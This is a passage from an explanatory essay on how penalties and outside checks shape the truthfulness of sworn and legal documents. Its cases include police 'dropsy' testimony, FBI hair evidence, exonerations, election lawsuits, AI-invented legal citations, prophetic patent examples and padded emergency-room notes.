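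New York's courts are a rare case where the reward for lying rose sharply while the oath and the perjury law stayed the same. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the US Supreme Court barred state prosecutors from using evidence from illegal police searches. Before the ruling, an officer could admit in court to searching someone for no good reason without harming the case, but afterwards the same admission could set the defendant free.

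If a suspect drops drugs on the ground, however, an officer can pick them up without a search. In a 1970 ruling, Younger, a New York judge who had also practiced in the city's courts, wrote that for a few months after *Mapp*, officers kept describing their searches truthfully and judges threw out the evidence. Then, he wrote, officers began to testify that suspects had dropped their drugs, often in the same words from case to case. Lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony.

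Younger quotes a 1968 study by Barlow, who counted drug complaints in Manhattan in which officers alleged that the suspect had dropped the drugs.

| Officers | Before *Mapp* | After *Mapp* |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformed | 69 | 128 |
| Plainclothes | 32 | 55 |
| Narcotics Squad | 205 | 298 |
| Total | 306 | 481 |

The total rose by 57%, but if drug arrests also rose by 57%, the share of suspects who supposedly dropped their drugs did not change. Officers may also have changed how they worked, for example by watching suspects for longer and waiting for them to get rid of something. The complaints are also charging documents, which may not match what officers later said on the witness stand.

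Before *Mapp*, officers had little reason to invent a drop but still reported 306 of them, so some suspects probably do drop their drugs when they see the police. If only officers' honesty had changed after the ruling, the 175 extra claims would be false, or 36% of the claims made after it. That assumption is too strong for the 36% to be a real estimate, but the calculation shows that even a large increase in lying would leave many honest accounts among the false ones.

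Judges couldn't tell true testimony from false. In the case before Judge Younger, a patrolman testified that James McMurty had dropped a container of marijuana on seeing a patrol car. McMurty, who had several convictions, testified that he would not have dropped it because he knew an illegal search was his only defense. Younger could have believed either man if he had heard only that man's testimony. New York law required the defendant to prove that the search was illegal, and evenly balanced testimony didn't prove it, so Younger reluctantly let the prosecution use the marijuana.

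Under that rule, an officer's lie succeeds unless someone can show that it is false. Manhattan's District Attorney wanted to place the burden of proof on prosecutors. In *People v. Berrios*, his office told the state's highest court that judges, prosecutors and police officials had long believed officers were tailoring their testimony in a "substantial but indeterminable percentage" of dropsy cases. Chief Judge Fuld quoted the statement in his dissent. The other side replied that the evidence relied on one event having followed another, and that treating every officer as a suspect was wrong. The court kept the rule by four votes to three.

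The District Attorney's office also warned against changing the rule for dropsy cases alone, because a dishonest officer could switch to another familiar story. The students who wrote public LinkedIn profiles seem to have made a similar switch when they lied more about their interests, which nobody could check.

### Police testimony and cameras

Police officers continued to give false testimony after the dropsy cases. *‘Testilying’ by Police*, a 2018 investigation by The New York Times, describes a woman whom officers charged after finding a gun in her apartment. One officer described a laundry bag, but video from a hallway camera showed no such bag. When her lawyer tried to play the video in court, prosecutors dropped the case. By then she had gone to court nearly 16 times, according to Splinter's *NYPD Officers Have Given False Testimony in Dozens of Cases*.

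The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *New York Times investigates “testilying” by police* (2018) recounts that the newspaper's reporters found more than 25 occasions since January 2015 on which a judge or prosecutor decided that a key part of an officer's testimony was probably untrue. The police department told the newspaper that there were only "a small handful of these cases every year" among 36,000 officers. Both statements can be true, since 25 cases in about three years is roughly eight a year. But the count includes only lies that a judge or prosecutor noticed and that reporters could trace, often in sealed files.

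Officials have few opportunities to notice when police lie under oath. Most criminal cases end in a plea or a dismissal before any officer testifies, according to The Appeal, a criminal justice news site. Prosecutors are often best placed to spot a lie, but they usually don't voice their doubts. *From Dropsy to Testilying* (2019), a law review article, cites research in which prosecutors filed charges without checking what the police had told them. Larry Cunningham, a former prosecutor who has studied the subject for 20 years, told The Appeal that there is "still no good data" on how often police commit perjury.

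Video could discourage officers from lying by raising the chance of detection. The New York police department's top lawyer, quoted by The New York Times, said it was "harder for a cop to lie today" because there were cameras everywhere. This is a reasonable prediction from Becker's model, but it isn't a measurement. Cameras may also make lying look more common at first, because they expose more of it.

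### Sincere experts and hair evidence

The highest error rate yet found in sworn testimony comes from expert witnesses, many of whom probably believed their own testimony. Before DNA tests on hair became routine around 2000, examiners at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with a suspect's hair. Their testimony helped convict three men whom DNA evidence later helped clear. The FBI then agreed to review its old cases with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and a national association of defense lawyers.

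*FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), an announcement by the defense lawyers' association NACDL, gives the review's first results, which cover 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had helped the prosecution. The reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed.

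The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* explains that an error here means testimony that went beyond what the science could support. It doesn't mean that the hair came from someone else or that the defendant was innocent. Suppose one person in 50 has hair that looks the same under a microscope. In a city of a million people, 20,000 would match, so an examiner could truthfully testify that the defendant was one of them, but not that the hair was the defendant's. Nobody knew whether the actual figure was one in 50 or one in 5,000, because scientists had no accepted statistics on how common particular hair features are.

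The 96% is the share of trials with at least one exaggerated sentence, so the share of all the examiners' statements that were wrong must have been much lower. Only 28 examiners were involved, they shared a way of working, and 26 of them had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. The result is closer to one mistake repeated in hundreds of trials than to hundreds of separate mistakes, much as hundreds of SPACs restated their accounts over the same misreading of the rules on warrants. The 96% should not be applied to fingerprint examiners or doctors.

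The review assessed the examiners' statements, not their beliefs, so some may have exaggerated knowingly. But it is unlikely that nearly all of them committed perjury. If most were sincere, a longer prison sentence for perjury would not have changed their testimony.

Cross-examination is supposed to catch mistakes like these, yet the practice lasted for decades, perhaps partly because defense lawyers had few experts to turn to. The FBI had trained several hundred state and local examiners, and its courses included some of the same flawed language. DNA testing, which did not depend on the examiners' judgment, finally exposed the problem.

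### What exonerations can and can't tell us

Exonerations, in which officials clear someone after a wrongful conviction, are the largest collection of cases with known false testimony. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 from 2024. A case can have several causes, so the percentages for each cause add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing factor, 2024 | Cases | Share |
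|---|---|---|
| Perjury or other false accusation | 106 | 72% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 42 | 29% |
| Perjury by an official | 39 | 27% |
| Mistaken identification by a witness | 38 | 26% |

Levy (2026) reports in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* that, by April 2026, the Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, and 39 of them (40%) involved false or misleading forensic evidence. These totals grow as researchers find more cases. The Registry has since added 11 exonerations to its count for 2024.

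The share of all trials that involve perjury could be far below 72%, and even below 7%, because the Registry contains only convictions that went wrong, and false testimony is one of the main causes. Suppose witnesses lie in 500 of 10,000 trials, or 5%. If 2% of those 500 trials and 0.04% of the other 9,500 end in an exoneration, there would be 10 exonerations from trials with lies and about 4 from trials without. Lies would then appear in about 71% of exonerations, although 95% of the trials had none.

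The category of perjury or false accusation also includes false accusations that nobody repeated under oath, such as a lie to the police that led to a guilty plea. One corrupt officer can also dominate the figures. In 2024, 17 of the 26 exonerations in Texas resulted from the misconduct of one former narcotics officer in Houston. In Chicago, more than 200 people have been cleared of possessing drugs and weapons that a police sergeant and his colleagues had planted.

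Mistaken identifications are the clearest examples of honest error. Los Angeles police accused Charlotte Pleytez of murder, and in 2009 a court convicted her and another defendant after a witness wrongly identified them. Both were sentenced to 50 years to life. They were cleared in December 2024, when new evidence identified the real killers. A witness who makes this kind of mistake doesn't commit perjury, because they believe their testimony, and that belief may make them more convincing.

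No one knows the error rate of testimony in general. The IRS can audit a random sample of tax returns, but courts have no similar way to check witnesses, and most testimony can't be checked against anything. Police video offers a partial solution. Researchers could compare a random sample of officers' sworn statements with video of the events they describe and count the differences. They would still learn little about testimony on events that no camera recorded, when a witness's word matters most.

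## Court filings, patents and medical notes

Judges can punish a lawyer for failing to check a filing, although they can't punish a witness for an honest mistake. Patent applicants and doctors also risk losing legal rights, money or a license if they write something false. In all three fields, though, some statements are much more likely to be checked than others.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

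Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers nearly every document a lawyer files in a civil case in American federal court. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the factual claims have evidence behind them and the legal arguments have some basis in law. A lawyer who doesn't yet have the evidence but expects to find it can still make the claim, but has to say so.

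Under Rule 11, a court can generally sanction a lawyer who sincerely believed a baseless claim if a competent lawyer would have looked into it first. This gives lawyers a reason to check their facts, as the unrelated Section 11 of the Securities Act does for companies selling shares.

An opponent can ask for sanctions, or the judge can impose them unprompted. They often include paying the opponent's legal fees, as an election law scholar explains in Snopes' *Why Trump’s Election Fraud Claims Aren’t Showing Up in His Lawsuits* (2020). But when an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the claim without penalty.

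Lawyers also owe judges a professional duty of candor. They must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law, and they must correct one they have already made. If the other side overlooks a binding decision that directly hurts the lawyer's case, the lawyer has to point it out, but lawyers usually don't have to volunteer damaging facts.

### Election fraud claims inside and outside court

After the 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump insisted in public that fraud had cost him the election. His campaign's lawyers were more careful in front of judges. In Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, the campaign challenged 592 mail ballots because details on their envelopes were incomplete. The judge asked the campaign's lawyer, Jonathan Goldstein, whether he was alleging fraud. Goldstein avoided the question at first, but when asked again he replied, "To my knowledge at present, no," according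 to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog.

In Philadelphia, another campaign lawyer, Linda Kerns, confirmed to a judge that she was not relying on allegations of fraud or misconduct (Law&Crime's *Trump Campaign Attorney Admits in Court*). In the campaign's federal lawsuit over Pennsylvania's results, Rudy Giuliani conceded that "this is not a fraud case", and the appeals court quoted him when it ruled against the campaign (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog). Jenna Ellis, a lawyer on the same team, then tweeted for herself and Giuliani that Pennsylvania's courts were covering up "allegations of massive fraud" (Good Morning America's *Federal appeals court issues stinging rejection of Trump campaign election fraud lawsuit*).

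These examples are close to a matched comparison because they cover the same election and campaign. Legal experts told Law&Crime that Goldstein's answer was typical of a lawyer unwilling to risk sanctions or professional discipline. But Goldstein and Kerns were not the people making the loudest claims outside court, so character could partly explain the difference. Giuliani is a better test because he took both positions himself.

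The threat of sanctions may also not be the main reason for the lawyers' caution. The scholar writing for Snopes thinks the most compelling reason was that a lawyer who alleges fraud soon has to show a judge the evidence, so an unsupported claim wastes time. Lawyers would have this reason to be cautious even without any penalty, because a judge would still check the evidence.

Giuliani's concession shows how much the questioning mattered. Election Judgments, an online collection of rulings, reproduces part of the transcript. Giuliani had argued fraud for about 20 transcript pages when opposing counsel pointed out that the complaint didn't allege it, and Giuliani's own co-counsel agreed. When the judge asked whether he was alleging fraud, he said yes. He conceded only after the judge directed him to the text of the complaint. A New York court suspended his law license in 2021 over false statements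 about the election, including some he had made outside court.

Other lawyers did allege fraud in court. Sidney Powell, an ally of President Trump, filed a complaint in Georgia that described a wide conspiracy but offered little evidence. In a separate Georgia lawsuit, Trump and his lawyers claimed that Fulton County had counted votes from 10,315 dead people, 2,560 felons and 2,423 unregistered voters. One of those lawyers, John Eastman, warned colleagues that Trump now knew some of the allegations were inaccurate, so he should not sign a new statement verifying them.

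In 2022, a federal judge in a dispute over Eastman's emails found that Trump had signed anyway. According to Axios' *Emails reveal warning to Trump team about fraud claims* (2022), the lawyers had added a footnote stating that Trump was relying only on data others had provided, which the judge saw as an attempt to disclaim responsibility. Signing under threat of punishment did not keep the figures out, but it did lead the lawyers to add a disclaimer.

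### One side's allegations

Even a careful complaint gives only one side's story. The complaint and the defendant's answer, together called *pleadings*, are meant to establish what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a complaint makes 50 factual claims and the answer flatly denies 30 of them. In each of those 30 disputes, one side is wrong, yet both lawyers may have complied with Rule 11. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the case early normally assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true, so letting the case continue doesn't confirm them.

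People generally can't be sued for defamation over statements in their pleadings that are pertinent to the lawsuit, usually even if they knew the statements were false. Courts allow this so that people can bring disputes to a judge without fearing a second lawsuit. Someone who invents a damaging story about a neighbor could therefore owe heavy damages for publishing it in a newspaper, but would mainly risk sanctions for putting it in a complaint.

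### Citations invented by AI

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models can produce a convincing citation, with a case name, volume and page number, for a decision that doesn't exist. In the first well-known American example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined lawyers $5,000 for relying on invented cases and then misleading the court about them.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often ChatGPT invents legal citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions, released between 2023 and 2025, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for the early versions, 1.23% for the best version of 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late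 2025.

Even when few citations are invented, most documents can contain at least one. If a brief has 20 citations and each independently has a 6.57% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 74%. At 1.23% per citation, it is 22%. A lawyer who files such a brief without checking it will often mislead the judge unintentionally.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on invented material of this kind. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve made-up decisions, but some involve made-up facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which the invented material was police testimony.

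Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, who have no license to lose, and 587 involved lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group filed, so the count doesn't show that lawyers are more careful.

### How judges punish them

Most of the penalties are mild. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. In 158 entries the lawyer had to pay, and the median amount was $3,000. Many of the other entries in Charlotin's database record only a warning or an order to explain what happened.

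A few lawyers have paid much more. The largest amount Vaquill found was $110,204. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a lawyer who had to pay more than $55,000 in fees. The court also reported the lawyer to the Alabama State Bar and recommended that it find the lawyer incompetent to practice. But according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, two Seventh Circuit judges responded to what their dissenting colleague called "an astonishing number" of bad citations with a reminder to be careful.

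A typical fine may be too small to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer working for a fixed fee needs three hours, worth $300 each, to check a brief. If skipping the check carries a 10% chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is $300, while the check costs $900. Embarrassment, angry clients and the small risk of suspension make the real incentive to check stronger than this.

Even a personal warning doesn't always keep invented cases out of court filings. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the court not to cite invented cases again, then cited more in the next sentence. This seems unlikely to be a calculated lie, since anyone who looked up the cases would find that they don't exist. A penalty deters an author who knows a statement is false, but this lawyer apparently didn't read what he was signing.

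Judges do reward honesty after someone has found a mistake, which encourages lawyers to admit it then, but not earlier. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of new cases rose sharply in 2025 and has fallen during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, "all things considered".

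Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 earlier cases in the current total, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions this year.

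The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law. A judge can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may have to read a whole decision to see that it doesn't support the lawyer's point. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 study found false information in 17% to 33% of answers from research tools built for lawyers.

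Charlotin's database counts only cases in which a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it. Judges have also become more alert. A commentator in Above the Law recalls that before AI, misquotations by lawyers almost never led to sanctions. Yet when Liu and colleagues tested an AI citation checker on excerpts from briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, it found more than ten citation errors that the original lawyers had missed.

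Dividing the count by the number of lawsuits doesn't solve the problem. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares an earlier count of 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or one in about 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true figure is almost certainly higher, because some bad citations escape notice. The 40 million also include lawsuits in which nobody used AI, and presumably many in which nobody cited a case at all.

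To measure the error rate, researchers would have to check citations whether or not anyone had complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports such an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of a random sample of court filings would show whether lawyers, who can be sanctioned for invented references, produce fewer of them than scientists, who mostly face no such penalty.

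### Experiments that never happened

An inventor can lawfully describe a made-up experiment in a patent, although a lawyer who cites a made-up case has broken the rules. A patent gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from using an invention. In the United States and many other countries, the applicant has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled researcher to make and use it, but doesn't have to show that it has been built and works.

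Applicants can therefore include *prophetic examples*, which describe experiments nobody has done and the results the inventor expects. Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, explain that this is lawful as long as the example isn't in the past tense. One patent reads, "A 46-year-old woman presents with pain," then describes her treatment with botulinum toxin and how long her relief lasts. The present tense indicates that the woman probably doesn't exist.

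Freilich's *Prophetic Patents*, which covers more than two million patents and applications, estimates that about 17% of the examples in American chemistry and biology patents are prophetic and that almost a quarter of the patents have at least one, as reported by Freilich and Ouellette. In their own study, Freilich and Ouellette identified prophetic examples by their tense. That method would misclassify a real experiment described in the present tense and miss a fictional one described in the past tense.

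Scientists read patents but seem not to know the rule. Freilich took 100 random patents that contained only prophetic examples and that a scientific article or book had cited for a specific point. In 99 of them, the citation didn't make clear that the information was a prediction. One author wrote that a chemical reaction "has been carried out", although the patent only predicted it. Because the sample included only cited patents, it doesn't show how often scientists cite patents of this kind.

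Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 people who write patents. Those who used prophetic examples said that inventors often lack the time or money to test every variation before filing. For example, someone who has made one protein might add untested examples with slightly different versions, so that a competitor can't avoid the patent by changing one building block.

But the interviewees agreed that a patent would be just as strong if the predictions were clearly labeled. Several suggested that unlabeled examples could also impress investors who can't tell them from real experiments. Freilich and Ouellette conclude that a label would remove only the benefit of confusing people, and they propose a heading such as "hypothetical experiment".

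A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant presented a prediction as a real result to deceive the patent office. A prediction may also fail to support the patent. Inf'OGM, a French news site on genetically modified organisms, describes a patent that was revoked after its owner couldn't show that a prophetic example, which describes a predicted result, was sufficient on its own.

These penalties protect the patent office, whose examiners know the tense rule. They do little to protect chemists or anyone else who takes the text at face value, including developers who train language models on patents. As with Samuel Bronston's answer about the Swiss bank accounts, every sentence can satisfy the law and still leave an ordinary reader with a false belief.

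### Emergency doctors' notes

A reader who knows the tense rule can usually pick out the fictional experiments in a patent, but in a medical record, an examination that never happened looks the same as one that did. A doctor who writes a false note can lose their license, and can face fraud charges if the note supports a bill. Usually, though, only the patient sees what the doctor does, and patients rarely compare it with the note.

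For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency doctors through 180 visits at two American hospitals. The doctors were licensed but still in specialist training. The observers made audio recordings and noted each part of the physical examination. The doctors had agreed to this but believed the researchers were studying how they spent their time.

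The comparison first covered the *review of systems*, questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the lungs or the skin. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems that the notes listed as reviewed. A typical note listed 14 systems, and the recording supported five. For the physical examination, the observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems for which the note described something they could have seen.

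The 38.5% depends on how the researchers treated a stock phrase. In more than half of the notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, and the researchers took this to mean all 14. When they counted only the systems that the doctor had listed individually, the share confirmed rose to 54.2%. But when a symptom could belong to more than one system, they assigned it in whichever way made the note look more accurate.

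Money is a likely reason for the excess. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, began to tie doctors' pay to what their notes recorded. A longer list of questions and examinations could justify a higher bill, and electronic records let doctors fill a whole section with standard text in a few clicks. Fear of malpractice suits may also contribute, since a recorded examination can help a doctor's defense.

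The notes were much more reliable about the patient's actual problem. The table shows how many recorded examinations the observers could not confirm.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, genitals and urinary tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal, genital or urinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

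The observers failed to confirm 7 of the 101 recorded examinations that matched the reason for the visit (7%), and 75 of the 155 that didn't (48%). The doctors seem to have examined what was relevant to the visit and padded the rest of the note. Another doctor treating the same patient could probably rely on the relevant part, but a researcher using thousands of such notes to study healthy ears would be badly misled.

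Some of the unconfirmed items may have been real. Ten of the twelve observers were students, who might have missed a quick glance at a patient's throat, and doctors sometimes saw patients when no observer was present. The sample is also small and comes from a single training program. Three of the original twelve doctors withdrew their data when they learned the real purpose of the study. Medicare has since changed its payment rules, for office visits in 2021 and for emergency visits in 2023, so that listing more items no longer raises doctors' pay. Padding may therefore have decreased.

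At one of the hospitals, human scribes helped write nearly all the notes. Scribes made little difference to accuracy, as the observers confirmed 36.7% of the systems reviewed in visits with a scribe and 40.1% in visits without one. Many doctors now use software that records the visit and drafts the note from the recording. If hospitals kept these recordings, researchers could check whether doctors asked the documented questions in far more visits than Berdahl and colleagues could observe. They would still need an observer or a camera for the physical examination, because doctors can do parts of it, such as looking in the patient's ears, without speaking.

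## What the accurate documents have in common

The emergency doctors wrote accurately about the patient's main complaint and padded the rest of the note, although they could have lost their licenses over any line. American tax returns are similarly more accurate about wages than about business profits. The table therefore lists parts of a document separately when their accuracy differs.

| Document | Who can check the claim | Chance of a check | Author's gain from a falsehood | Can the author stay silent? | Kind of claim | Accuracy |
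|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return: wages | Employer, IRS | Near certain | Lower tax | No | Past fact | 1% of dollars wrong |
| Tax return: sole proprietor's profit | Usually only the taxpayer | Low | Lower tax | No | Past fact, some judgement | 57% of dollars wrong |
| Audited annual report | Auditors, SEC, employees | Certain, but only for a sample | Higher share price | Sometimes | Past facts and estimates | 3% of companies a year announce a serious correction; perhaps two in three frauds stay hidden |
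| SPAC merger forecast | Anyone, but years later | Low before the vote | Approval of the deal, higher price | Yes | Forecast | Companies met 35% of revenue forecasts |
| Trial results sent to the FDA | FDA staff, who hold the plan | Near certain for the main result | Approval of the drug | No | Past fact | No error rate; FDA reviews cover failed trials that journals omit |
| Press release on an FDA rejection | FDA staff | Low before 2025 | Higher share price | Often | Past fact | Typically accurate, but covered 14% of the FDA's reasons |
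| Gujarat audit, old system | Regulator | Very low | Repeat business | No | Measurement | 29 points too many passing readings |
| Gujarat audit, new system | Independent engineers | 20% | Little | No | Measurement | 5 points too many |
| Police testimony on a street search | Suspect, sometimes video | Low | Evidence stays in the case | Unless a lawyer asks | Past fact | Unknown |
| Expert testimony on hair | Other experts, later DNA tests | Low for decades | Unclear | Unless a lawyer asks | Judgement | Errors in 96% of reviewed trials |
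| Citations in a court filing | Anyone who looks up the case | Fairly high | Saved time | Mostly | Past fact | Unknown |
| Prophetic example in a patent | Nobody until someone tries it | Low | Broader patent | Yes | Forecast | Unknown |
| Doctor's note: the patient's complaint | Patient, next doctor | Moderate | Little | No | Past fact | Observers confirmed 93% |
| Doctor's note: other examinations | Patient | Very low | Higher bill | Yes | Past fact | Observers confirmed 52% |

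Apart from Gujarat's 20%, the chances of a check are rough judgements. The accuracy figures also use different units, so a precise ranking of all the rows would be meaningless. Comparisons within each pair are more useful because both sides use the same unit. The pairs are two lines of a tax return, two audit systems and two parts of a doctor's note.

### When someone else knows the facts

In all three pairs, the more accurate text concerned something that another person already knew or was likely to look at. The IRS uses "visibility" to mean the extent to which outside reports and tax withholding cover a kind of income. A wage is visible because the employer records it. Similarly, a failed drug trial is visible to the FDA because the agency received the plan beforehand.

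The facts in an annual report are partly visible, because a large company can't easily run a fraud without its staff noticing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them, and detection did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward. A plumber who works alone for cash has no colleagues who could expose a fraud.

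Unreported business income is the clearest example of low accuracy where only the author knows the facts. Street searches are weaker evidence, since nobody knows how often officers lied about them.

Court citations don't fit the pattern so well. Anyone can look up a case, yet lawyers still file invented ones. This may be because a judge finds an invented case only after the lawyer has filed it. Denmark's tax agency, by contrast, fills in wages before taxpayers see the return, and auditors correct a company's draft before investors read it. These earlier checks remove errors whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A later check can prevent a false statement only if the author expects the check and either knows the statement is false or is worried enough to verify it.

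Some of the differences in the table arise because some claims are harder to verify than others. No one could have verified a SPAC company's four-year forecast on the day it appeared, however honest the managers were. But even among claims about past income, the error rate ranges from 1% to 57%, so the kind of claim can't explain all of the differences.

### What authors leave out

Omissions are easiest to notice when the author has to fill in a fixed form or has filed a plan in advance. In a press release, an author who fears a lawsuit can often say less. But securities law covers some omissions. Dyck and colleagues describe an earlier collection of securities fraud lawsuits in which 35% of the cases concerned companies that had failed to disclose an underlying legal violation, such as Sotheby's price fixing.

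Liability can also make companies say more. After the Silicon Graphics ruling made lawsuits harder to bring, western companies became about 6% less likely to publish any earnings forecast in a given year, according to the American Accounting Association. But Bourveau and colleagues found that companies disclosed more after states restricted derivative suits.

Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They looked at information asymmetry, meaning that some investors know more than others. After a ruling that weakened class actions, companies published less, but information asymmetry did not change significantly. It rose after the state laws, even though companies published more, so the number of forecasts is a poor measure of how much readers learn. Boone and colleagues point out that class actions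 under Rule 10b-5 concern disclosure itself, while derivative suits can concern any kind of corporate wrongdoing. The state laws may therefore have changed how companies operated, and those changes may have left some investors less well informed despite the extra forecasts. If Donelson and colleagues are right that the laws barely affected lawsuits, the rise in information asymmetry needs some other explanation.

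### Shared mistakes and rewards for lying

Liability did little to prevent mistakes that a whole profession shared, such as the hair examiners' exaggerations or the SPACs' misreading of the rules on warrants, because most of the people who made them had no obvious reason to suspect an error. An outside check also fails if the checker makes the same mistake. In Gujarat, the engineers who rechecked pollution readings used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. They could catch an auditor who had invented a number, but if the equipment had read too low for everyone, the two sets of readings would still have agreed. DNA testing could expose the hair examiners' mistakes because it was a different method.

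The law can even make lying more attractive. Legislators and judges usually think about the penalty for lying (Becker's *L*), but their rules often also determine the gain (*g*). *Mapp v. Ohio* gave police officers a reason to claim falsely that suspects had dropped drugs, and Medicare's old payment rules gave doctors a reason to list more examinations.

Suppose a factory expects to lose 200,000 rupees if the regulator learns that it is over the pollution limit. A false passing reading is then worth up to that much to the factory, which can share the gain with its auditor. If the state doubles the penalty for pollution, the false reading is worth up to 400,000 rupees, but the auditor's expected penalty for lying stays the same. Stricter pollution law would then make the audit reports less truthful unless rechecks became more frequent or the auditor's penalty rose.

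### How strong the evidence is

The Danish tax letters and the Gujarat audits are the best evidence, because closer checks were assigned at random while the official penalty stayed the same. But the letters went only to employees, and the Gujarat reform changed several things at once. Duflo and colleagues also selected old-system plants for rechecking to cover auditors who worked under both systems, rather than at random, so the gap for all old-system plants may differ somewhat from 29 points.

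Experiments on oaths and pledges also used random assignment, but participants had only small sums at stake and no risk of prison. None of the randomized studies outside the laboratory changed the legal penalty for a false statement, so direct evidence about liability has to come from weaker designs.

Natural experiments are the next strongest evidence. The Silicon Graphics ruling was nearly a matter of chance, because the Ninth Circuit assigns its judges at random. Hopkins notes that two of the three judges on the case were among the court's most conservative, and that they outvoted one of its most liberal. Different judges could have ruled the opposite way. But this one ruling affected hundreds of companies at once, so the end of the technology boom could still explain some of what followed. In Gujarat, by contrast, a boom or recession would have affected plants under both systems.

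*Securities Law Precedents, Legal Liability, and Financial Reporting Quality* (Huang, 2023) describes a study based on 321 decisions by regional appeals courts from 1999 to 2021, 127 of them about alleged breaches of accounting rules. Huang and three colleagues scored each region's courts on how often they had sided with companies, giving more weight to decisions that lower courts cited often. The statute was the same everywhere, but judges in some regions had made it harder to use.

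The state laws on derivative suits are weaker evidence, because they may not have reduced the risk of a lawsuit. Arthur Andersen's collapse is a better natural experiment, but it measures how much fraud stays hidden, not the amount that liability prevents.

Matched texts rank third. Comparing them can show that two accounts of the same event differ, but usually not why. Turner and colleagues found that journals reported failed antidepressant trials more openly for newer drugs than for older ones, and public registration is a plausible cause. But the newer trials were also larger, with a median of roughly 440 patients compared with 148, and large trials may be easier to publish. Selective reporting isn't limited to antidepressants. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions, though these examples can't establish how common it is.

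Simple rates, such as restatements per year or the share of exonerations that involve perjury, are the weakest evidence about causes. The tax figures are better than most because they come from random audits, but they don't separate lies from mistakes.

### Penalties, checks or careful authors

One explanation for the pattern is that liability keeps authors honest, and checks matter only because they make the penalty believable. In a laboratory game, the threat of a fine reduced cheating by about a third. Huang reports that companies managed their earnings more aggressively in regions where courts were friendlier to them. Shareholders in those regions were also less likely to sue a company that had misreported, especially in milder cases, where intent is hard to prove.

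But the same companies also spent less on internal controls, paid lower fees to their auditors and had more weaknesses in their controls. This suggests that liability works partly by making companies pay for checking. (Auditors who are less afraid of lawsuits may also charge less for the same work, so the lower fees don't prove that they checked less.)

The opposite explanation is that verification alone makes documents accurate. Wikipedia came fairly close to Britannica in accuracy with no general penalty for errors. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully in the first year, when the researchers had not specified any punishment for failing a recheck. But those auditors could still lose their licenses and may have worried about losing future work.

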